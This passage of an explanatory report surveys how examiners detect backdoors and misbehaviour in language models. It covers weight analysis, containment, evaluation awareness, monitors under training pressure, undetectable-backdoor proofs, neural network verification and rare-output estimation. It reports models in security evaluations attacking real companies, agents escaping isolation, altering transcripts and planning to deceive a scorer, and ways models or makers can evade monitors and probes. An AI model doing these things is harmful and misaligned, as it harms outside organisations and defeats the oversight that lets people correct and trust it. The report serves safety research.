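Linear probes also take resources to prepare. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Training on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results, and they designed new kinds of probe partly to avoid this expense. Testing a monitor can also take a lot of human time. Anthropic estimates that people spent 1,736 hours trying to get past its final system.

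### The risk of running the model

Running a model exposes the examiner to whatever the model does during the run, which is the main argument for doing static checks before dynamic ones. Analysing the weights cannot set off a backdoor or send a command to another computer, although loading a weights file carries some risk because some file formats can contain code that runs when a program opens them. Running a model is most dangerous when the examiner knows least about it. Khilar makes this point about trigger searches, which execute a model because it might do something unwanted on an input nobody has guessed. Static findings can also tell the examiner which inputs to try, so fewer runs are necessary.

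Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that the risk exists even without a backdoor. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data by attacking a fictional company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

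In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. The model's reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but this did not make it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that everything was simulated.

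In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, of which only six were involved, or about one in 23,500. But that average is a poor guide to the risk of any particular run, since four of the six came from the same test and all six depended on the same kind of mistake. The incidents also mainly affected outsiders. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations while it investigated.

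Evaluation can be riskier than ordinary use of the same model. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses in deployment, to measure what the models could do. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

The incidents are good evidence that running a model can cause harm, but weaker evidence that static checks would have helped. The models were trying to complete the task they had been given, and nobody has suggested that they had backdoors, so even a perfect backdoor scan would have found nothing. To prevent the incidents, a static check would have had to predict how the models would behave when a test accidentally gave them internet access, and the methods discussed so far can't do that.

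Containment addresses the cause more directly. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs during the tests. Clearer instructions about which systems the models could attack might also have helped. The TrojAI evaluators were stricter with the detectors that outside teams submitted, running each in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) that stayed disconnected from the internet until the detector had finished. An examiner can do the same with a suspect model.

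Containment can still fail. Unlike Anthropic's models, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Stricter isolation can also make a test less realistic, especially if the examiner wants to know how an agent behaves online.

The containment a run needs depends on what the model can do during it. Recording activations on fixed text requires no tools or internet access, and the model doesn't have to write an answer. The activations are dynamic evidence, but recording them is much safer than letting an agent attack a network. An examiner who orders checks by risk would therefore run fixed probe inputs soon after weight analysis and leave tests with real tools until last.

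Static checks can also save time when there are many models to examine. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then verifying the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, and the weight analysis flags all 10 along with 6% of the clean models. The examiner then runs trigger inversion on about 69 models instead of 1,000. At 50 hours per model, this takes about 3,450 hours instead of 50,000. But this approach depends on the weight analysis catching the backdoored models, which becomes less likely as models get larger.

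Static checks can't replace dynamic ones, because 59 of the 69 flagged models are clean and the examiner needs further tests to find out which. If the weight analysis has turned up a possible trigger phrase, the examiner can often test it safely by giving the model the phrase with no tools connected and reading the output. If the suspected behaviour involves tools, the examiner can provide simulated ones, but has to make sure they really are simulated.

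## Which signals can the model or its maker influence?

A clean result is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model or its maker could have arranged it to hide something. The model can respond to an examination only while it is running, but the maker can shape the signals before the examination starts. A maker is anyone who trains or alters the model, including developers, customers who fine-tune it and attackers who slip bad examples into its training data. Even an honest maker can weaken a signal by accident through ordinary training.

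### What a model can react to

A model can't change what an examiner finds in its saved weights, because the examiner reads them without running the model. It might have influenced the weights earlier if it recognised that it was being trained, since training adjusts them in response to its answers.

Recording activations on fixed probe inputs requires a forward pass, so a model could in principle process a probe differently because it looks like a test. Whether it can depends on how many clues the probe contains. The first five tokens of an unrelated text, which Minder and colleagues used, contain almost none, while a staged opportunity to commit fraud contains many. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found that open-weight models can lower what activation monitors detect when prompted to, but only imperfectly and in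 simple tasks.

A model that recognises a test can leave a clean output log by behaving well until the test is over. The log is accurate, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong. Agents with enough access can also alter the record, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI recommended tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts in guidelines published on September 29, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage prevents later changes to the record, but it can't correct for a model that behaved differently because it expected someone to look.

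A model has the most control over its chain of thought, because it writes every word and can write for a reader, real or imagined. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, planned around a transcript check that didn't exist. But they also wrote down their plans for deceiving the scorer, so expecting a reader doesn't always make the reasoning less revealing.

### What a maker can shape

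A model has less influence over its weights than over any other signal, so static evidence is well protected against the model. But its maker controls the weights directly, which leaves that evidence poorly protected if the maker is dishonest. For example, Khilar acknowledges that an attacker who knows how the trigger search scores tokens can defeat it.

A maker who knows the probe inputs can check the results before anyone else sees them. Suppose an examiner always tests the example network f on (3, 4), (1, 7), (5, 5) and (8, 6). Only (8, 6) reveals the last term. If the maker changes the weight −10 to −14, the output on (8, 6) falls from 30 to 10, the value the direct connections give by themselves. All four results now fit the rule 2·x1 − x2, but the last term still adds 20 to the output on (9, 9). An examiner can make this harder by choosing the probes after receiving a frozen copy of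 the model and keeping them private. The maker can then prepare only for the general kind of probe the examiner might use.

A model's operator decides which logs to keep and who may read them. For example, the first set of transcripts that OpenAI selected for METR left out most of the relevant activity. A developer can also train a model to reason more briefly, or show outsiders a summary instead of the original reasoning.

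### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by how frequently the model mentions a test in its reasoning or answer. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run.

Some open-weight models mention tests much less often. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge scored 3,000 responses from each of six models to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. The table shows what share of responses contained any sign of awareness and how many contained a clear one, meaning the model explicitly recognised the test or adapted its behaviour to it.

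| Model | Any sign of awareness | Clear cases among 3,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 3 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 6 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 3 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 2 |

Clear cases were extremely rare for every model. For the smaller Olmo model, the share with any sign of awareness rose from 0.5% before fine-tuning to 3.7% after the first stage, then fell to 2.5% after the second. Nearly all of those signs were weak or ambiguous. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 20.6%, because the models and tests were different.

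Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also miss most of the cases where it recognises a test, because it may be able to tell a test from ordinary use without ever saying so. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled nearly all of the traditional tests as evaluations.

The difference affects how far a test result can be trusted. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The tests will show a rate of 0.4%. An examiner who knew about the 80% could divide by 0.2 and recover the true rate. But if the model mentions being tested in only a quarter of the tests it recognises, an examiner who relies on those mentions will think it recognised 20%, divide by 0.8 and estimate 0.5%.

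Recognising whether a situation is real or a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and models can misjudge which it is. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target, while Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. A model that expects tests everywhere may be more dangerous in the real world, because it may think its actions have no victims.

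The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold is useful only if the measurement stays valid while developers try to meet it.

### Training against a signal

If a developer penalises a model whenever a signal suggests misbehaviour, training reinforces both better behaviour and misbehaviour that doesn't produce the signal, because both avoid the penalty.

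Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90 of them. The developer trains the model to avoid the monitor's flags, and in the next 1,000 runs the monitor flags only 5. If the monitor still catches 90% of the cheating, the model cheated in about 6 runs. If the model cheated as often as before, the monitor caught only 5% of the cheating. The number of flags is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer needs a signal that wasn't used in training, such as a separate check of what the model did.

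Training is the most direct form of this pressure, but selection also applies it. A developer who makes ten versions of a model and releases the one that passes a test makes that test less informative. If ten bad versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A threshold that blocks release has a similar effect if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes.

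The concern is greatest for chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. The score often comes from a grader, another model that reads the transcript. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that if the score depends on the reasoning text, the model may learn to write misleading reasoning. If the grader penalises written plans to cheat, for instance, training will reward cheating without writing a plan. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the model's reasoning at all.

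Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct pressure on it but leaves some indirect pressure, because graders still score the model's actions and answers, and training on those scores changes the same weights that produce the reasoning. A developer can reduce this pressure by fixing the tasks instead of penalising the reasoning. If a monitor finds a task that rewards cheating, the developer can repair the task so that it no longer does. OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning up training datasets in this way, with agents and human reviewers.

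Developers can also test whether a signal has survived training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. Outsiders usually can't tell which signals a developer trained against, because that requires access to training records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes an agreement for six people from Apollo Research to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI may remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

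### Whether a model contains a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest maker can plant backdoors in some networks with one hidden layer that no efficient algorithm can detect from the weights and training data. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For random Fourier feature networks, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard; such problems also underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For random ReLU networks, it assumes that the planted clique problem is hard.

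Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a trainer can plant backdoors in certain deep networks that even an examiner with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of detecting. However, their guarantee that nobody else can efficiently exploit the same weakness assumes that lattice problems are hard. The networks must take whole numbers in a limited range as inputs, their first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and their remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

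The "almost" depends on how strongly the first layer compresses its input. If the layer turns n numbers into m, an examiner's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, this bound is 0.1. An examiner sorting an even mix of honest and backdoored networks would then be right at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

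Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lets its owner change any input greatly while hardly changing the output. Honestly trained networks of this type have the same weakness, but nobody can find the necessary changes efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows one because they chose it while generating the first layer. An examiner with unlimited time could find such a change in either kind of network, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody had planted it. Whether these networks contain a backdoor depends largely on what the trainer knows, and the weights hold almost no evidence of that.

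More testing may not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. An examiner who can only query the original and backdoored versions then can't efficiently find an input on which they differ.

None of this shows that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The white-box theorems cover networks that are quite different from transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of these theorems to some language models, but it relies on cryptographic techniques that are far from practical, and even the models without backdoors must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The theorems are also consistent with the good results of weight classifiers in TrojAI, because the evaluators there didn't use cryptography to hide their backdoors.

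An attacker who can only poison data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model their secret rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of training examples. If a model can learn the rule from 2,000 labelled examples, a defender with 2,000 labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but whose triggers the defender couldn't learn to recognise.

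But this result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which might come from an investigation after an attack. An examiner with only a suspicious model doesn't have them.

The white-box constructions depend on tampering with the random numbers used in training, so a client could block them by supplying those numbers and requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This defense also helps only when the client already knows how to train the model and is paying just for the computation.

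### Whether an input is a trigger

A monitor in deployment has a narrower task than an examiner of the whole model, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function o from an agreed class.
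2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function b from the same class. It must satisfy P[b(x) ≠ o(x)] ≤ ε and b(x*) ≠ o(x*), so it differs from the original on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either o with a random input or b with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to work out which. The defender can see the full description of the function.

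A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins this game with high probability whatever the attacker does. The trigger must be drawn at random in the second step, after the attacker has chosen the original function. If the attacker knew the trigger beforehand, they could choose an original function that already had an exception there and make the "backdoored" version by removing it. The defender would then have to detect a backdoor in the function without the exception.

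An attacker can hide a change more easily in a more flexible class of rules. For example, a class might contain the rules that answer yes when x1 + x2 is greater than some number c, where x1 and x2 are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and all 121 pairs are equally likely. The attacker starts with c = 10, and the random trigger is (3, 4). To change the answer there, the attacker has to lower c to 6 or less, which changes the answers for all 38 pairs with a sum from 7 to 10. Even the most convenient trigger requires changing 10 answers, or 8% of the total, so with ε set to 5% no valid backdoor exists. If the class contains every possible rule, the attacker can change the answer on the trigger alone. The defender can't recognise the change, because any pattern of answers is equally normal in that class.

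The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which a class can give every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the rules with a cutoff and 121 for the class of all rules. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can almost always win if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict how a normal function would answer the suspect input and check whether the real answer matches. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is 1 in 10,000. The defender runs the function on about 2,000 random inputs and uses the results to make the prediction. There is at most a 20% chance that the attacker changed the answer to at least one of those inputs, so the defender repeats the process with new inputs and takes a majority vote. With enough votes, the chance of losing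 the game is at most about 1.5%.

This general strategy takes far too long for large problems, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what an efficient defender can do:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender detect triggers? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate (polynomial) size | Yes, if all inputs are equally likely and ε is small enough |
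| Circuits of polynomial size | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown |

The defence for decision trees takes little computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each extra question halves the share of inputs that follow the same path, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach an answer that takes 20 or more questions. The defender runs the tree once on the suspect input and rejects it if the path is unusually long. This defence combines a dynamic step, following one input, with knowledge of the tree's structure.

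The negative result for circuits also applies to neural networks because a large enough network can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make its inner workings unreadable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that construction, although a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

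A monitor may still be able to recognise a backdoor's trigger even when there is a proof that nobody can tell whether the model has a backdoor. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, each function in a class follows a complicated rule except at one input, for which it stores a separate answer. Suppose the original function has its exception at a random input, and the attacker moves it to the trigger, which is also random. A defender who examines the two functions separately can't tell which is backdoored, because each has one exception at a random input. But a defender who also has the suspect input only needs to check whether it is the exception.

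A defender may be able to neutralise a trigger without recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to every input before the model processes it, so that a small, precise change no longer has its intended effect. The defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

The positive results for monitors have limits too. The game has a single trigger drawn at random, but Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors let an attacker turn any input into a trigger. A defence that wins the game may therefore not stop these backdoors. Christiano and colleagues were also interested in models that learn by themselves to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Nobody draws the trigger at random in that case, and a defence based on learning could reproduce the problem, because learning caused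 it. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the one for decision trees does. A defender may also have the training data and other records of how the model developed, which could help. In their proof about circuits, a defender with one secret number from the construction could easily detect the trigger.

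## What can each signal certify about inputs that were never tried?

Nobody can try every input to a language model, so any assurance about its future behaviour has to cover inputs that were never tried. A proof covers every input in a stated range. A statistical bound puts a limit on how often a behaviour occurs, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. A learned prediction extends a pattern from past examples and carries no guarantee.

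### Three kinds of assurance about one network

Suppose an examiner wants to know what the example network

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 − x2 + 5·max(0, x1 + x2 − 10)

does when both inputs are between 0 and 4. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with the lowest and highest values it could have, and carries both through the calculation. The table shows the results for this range and for a wider one.

| Quantity | Inputs from 0 to 4 | Inputs from 0 to 6 |
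|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 12 |
| −x2 | −4 to 0 | −6 to 0 |
| x1 + x2 − 10 | −10 to −2 | −10 to 2 |
| Last term | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| Output, by interval arithmetic | −4 to 8 | −6 to 22 |
| Output, true range | −4 to 8 | −6 to 16 |

For inputs from 0 to 4, this proves that the last term is always zero, including for untested fractions. For inputs from 0 to 6, it gives the same sound but imprecise limit of 22 as the term-by-term analysis described earlier. Reaching 22 would require x2 to be 0 in one term and 6 in another.

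Now suppose the examiner can't see the weights but has a log of 1,000 independent inputs from the first range, and the last term was zero every time. If the last term were active on a share p of such inputs, the chance of getting 1,000 zeros would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The examiner can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. In general, if the term is zero on all n independent inputs, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

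This bound provides no evidence about the second range. If users start choosing inputs evenly between 0 and 6, the last term will be active about 5.6% of the time, almost 19 times the bound. The bound also assumes that the inputs are independent, so 1,000 requests from ten people who keep asking the same thing provide much less evidence. Because the bound shrinks slowly, an examiner needs 3 million clean results to show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million requests. Even then, a service with a billion requests a day could produce almost 1,000 bad answers daily.

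A weight classifier offers neither a proof nor a bound of this sort, so static evidence isn't necessarily sound. The classifier reads the weights without running the model, as interval arithmetic does, but it predicts from the suspect model's resemblance to other models, so it can fail when the suspect differs from the models it was trained on. Its results on held-out models can support a statistical bound, but only for suspect models from the same source, and an attacker has no reason to use that source.

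### Exact verification

An examiner can close the gap between 22 and 16 by considering the two states of the ReLU separately. The output is linear in each state, so standard methods can find its exact maximum for inputs from 0 to 6. When x1 + x2 is at most 10, the output is 2·x1 − x2, which is at most 12. When x1 + x2 is at least 10, the output is 7·x1 + 4·x2 − 50, which is at most 16, at (6, 6). This proves that 16 is the true maximum.

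But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may have 2^n. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10^90 cases.

Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of these. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems that starts with trial values for all the variables and corrects any that break a constraint. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, such as an input of −3 with an output of 2. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled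 only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

The worst case probably can't be avoided, because verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Anyone can easily check a proposed violation by running the network on it. But an algorithm that could always find violations efficiently would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution.

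The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the condition "a or b or not c" can be written as

1 − max(0, c − a − b),

which is 0 when c is 1 and the others are 0, and 1 in every other case. A network can add up hundreds of such conditions. Its output then equals the number of conditions only if some choice of zeros and ones satisfies them all, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a famously hard problem. (Further units can rule out fractional inputs.)

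### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which developers compare verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182.

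The best tools begin with straight-line bounds, which are more precise than intervals and much cheaper than splitting every ReLU. For inputs to f from 0 to 6, the value z before the ReLU is between −10 and 2. Throughout that range, max(0, z) is no greater than (z + 10)/6, the straight line that joins its two endpoints. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives

f(x1, x2) ≤ (17/6)·x1 − (1/6)·x2 ≤ 17.

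The limit falls from 22 to 17 without splitting. If the property requires a limit of 16.5, the tool splits the problem into cases and calculates new lines for each.

Each verification problem on the aircraft networks originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The task was to prove that its answer stays the same under small changes to anything from a single pixel to the entire image. Size isn't the only obstacle. The two vision transformers had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, because the team that proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. Even on networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems, though the set deliberately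 included 18 it had previously failed to solve.

One group of problems concerns language, though these methods are still far from verifying a chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights uses those numbers to classify the sentence, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The goal is to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere inside a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a new rewording could produce numbers outside the box.

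A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. In the main track, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 94. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers can run to check the claim. They can't check a claimed proof this way, so they usually discover a false one only if another tool finds a violation. To catch more errors, the competition includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that others can check.

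One entrant, SobolBox, works entirely by running networks on selected inputs. It reports that a property holds if the outputs from these runs stay within the required limits. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. On a set of 21 problems about image generators, the competition accepted 19 of its answers and penalised two.

Rounding can also make a proof slightly wrong about the deployed program. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Suppose a tool correctly proves that the formula for f never exceeds 16 on inputs from 0 to 6, but a computer returns 16.00001 for (6, 6). The 2026 rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

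### Forecasting rare behaviour from an evaluation

An examiner of a large language model can usually make only statistical claims about untried inputs, but can learn more from 1,000 queries than whether each answer was good or bad. A query that produced a harmless answer may have had a 1% chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model gives to one specific harmful answer.

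They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. They assume that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is 0.001 and Q(1,000) is 0.01. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 1.33 for 10,000 queries and 0.89 for 100,000, which correspond to Q values of about 0.05 and 0.13. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the evaluation.

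In the main test, researchers asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

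Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In this test, the average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply when a model acts freely.

Rare behaviour can become likely over many queries even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

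Like the 3/n bound, the method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. It also works only if the evaluation data contain some sign of the failure. A backdoor might raise the probability of a harmful answer only when the whole trigger is present. The ten highest values would then come from ordinary queries, and their trend would be irrelevant to the backdoor.

### Probabilities too small to observe

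Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities that ordinary sampling can't measure. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as fragments of Python code or strings of Spanish words. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's top choice for the next token.

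To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They selected 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods under test could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple counting would almost always have given zero.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the inputs to f are whole numbers from 0 to 10, with all 121 pairs equally likely, and the event is that the last term exceeds 40. This requires a sum above 18. An examiner could sample only the four pairs in which both inputs are 9 or 10. Three of them cause the event, but each pair is 121/4 times as common in this sample as it should be. The corrected estimate is

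(3/4) · (4/121) = 3/121,

which is the true probability. The correction works only if the new sample can include every input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find promising tokens, much as trigger inversion does.

The other approach was activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. The more successful version splits the activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs each recorded value of one with each recorded value of the other. For example, 100 runs of f might never produce a sum above 18, but pairing every recorded x1 with every recorded x2 gives 10,000 combinations, and some of their sums may exceed 18. If users who choose a large x1 tend to choose a small x2, the estimate will be too high.

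Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Both versions of importance sampling had lower average losses than activation extrapolation, which did better than naive sampling. A simple bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target.

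These comparisons were somewhat generous to the methods. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, which an examiner of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know. The tests also used prompts made of independently drawn tokens and defined the behaviour as a single token, whereas the worrying behaviours of real models involve long answers or actions. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to check whether an output counts as a more complex behaviour, such as writing faulty code. Any method that analyses the internals would then have to handle both models.

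A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no input that causes the event, so its estimate is zero. Activation methods tend to overestimate rare events, because parts of the activations can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper also describes dividing a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event can be treated as six successive stages, each with a one-in-ten probability, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each stage.

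Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't have to find a bad input, even though importance sampling gave better results. Their example is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit string called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling fails. But an examiner who treats the hash as random can estimate the probability of any particular value as 1 in 2^256. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) makes a similar case for examining internals, using a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

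### Estimates from the weights alone

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since made this problem more specific. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reoriented its work in 2025 around one goal, understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. The work is based on a belief that ARC calls the matching sampling principle, which is roughly that for any estimate someone can get by sampling, there should be a way to get an equally good one by reasoning about the network's structure.

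The average output of f shows how such an estimate might work. Suppose again that both inputs are random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Each has an average of 5 and a variance of 10, so x1 + x2 − 10 has an average of 0 and a variance of 20. If we pretend that this value follows a bell curve, its average after the ReLU is √20/√(2π), or 1.78. The estimated average output is then

2·5 − 5 + 5·1.78 = 13.92.

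The true average is 14.09, so the calculation was off by 0.17 without using any inputs. Random sampling would need about 9,000 runs for its typical error to be that small. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs. Trying all 121 pairs would be easier here, but a larger network has too many inputs for that.

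This estimate is static but not sound. It relies on an approximation that happened to work, and the calculation does not guarantee that the true average is within 0.17 of the estimate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a much more developed method of this kind is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. The networks are wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate layers of weights and activation functions. They are untrained, so their weights are random. Random weights suit such approximations because each unit adds up many small, unrelated contributions. Training creates relationships between the weights, including any backdoor. The result is therefore an early step towards estimating rare failures in trained language models. ARC has started a public contest with the competition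 platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random MLPs.

### A probability or a trigger

Showing that a model can misbehave is easier than showing that it can't. One run on (8, 6) proves that f can output 30, and anyone with a copy of f can repeat it. No number of runs on other inputs could prove that f never outputs 30.

Weight analysis usually produces only a probability that a model has a backdoor, so the model's maker can reasonably reply that the detector is sometimes wrong. Running the detector again can't settle the dispute, because it will produce the same result on the same weights.

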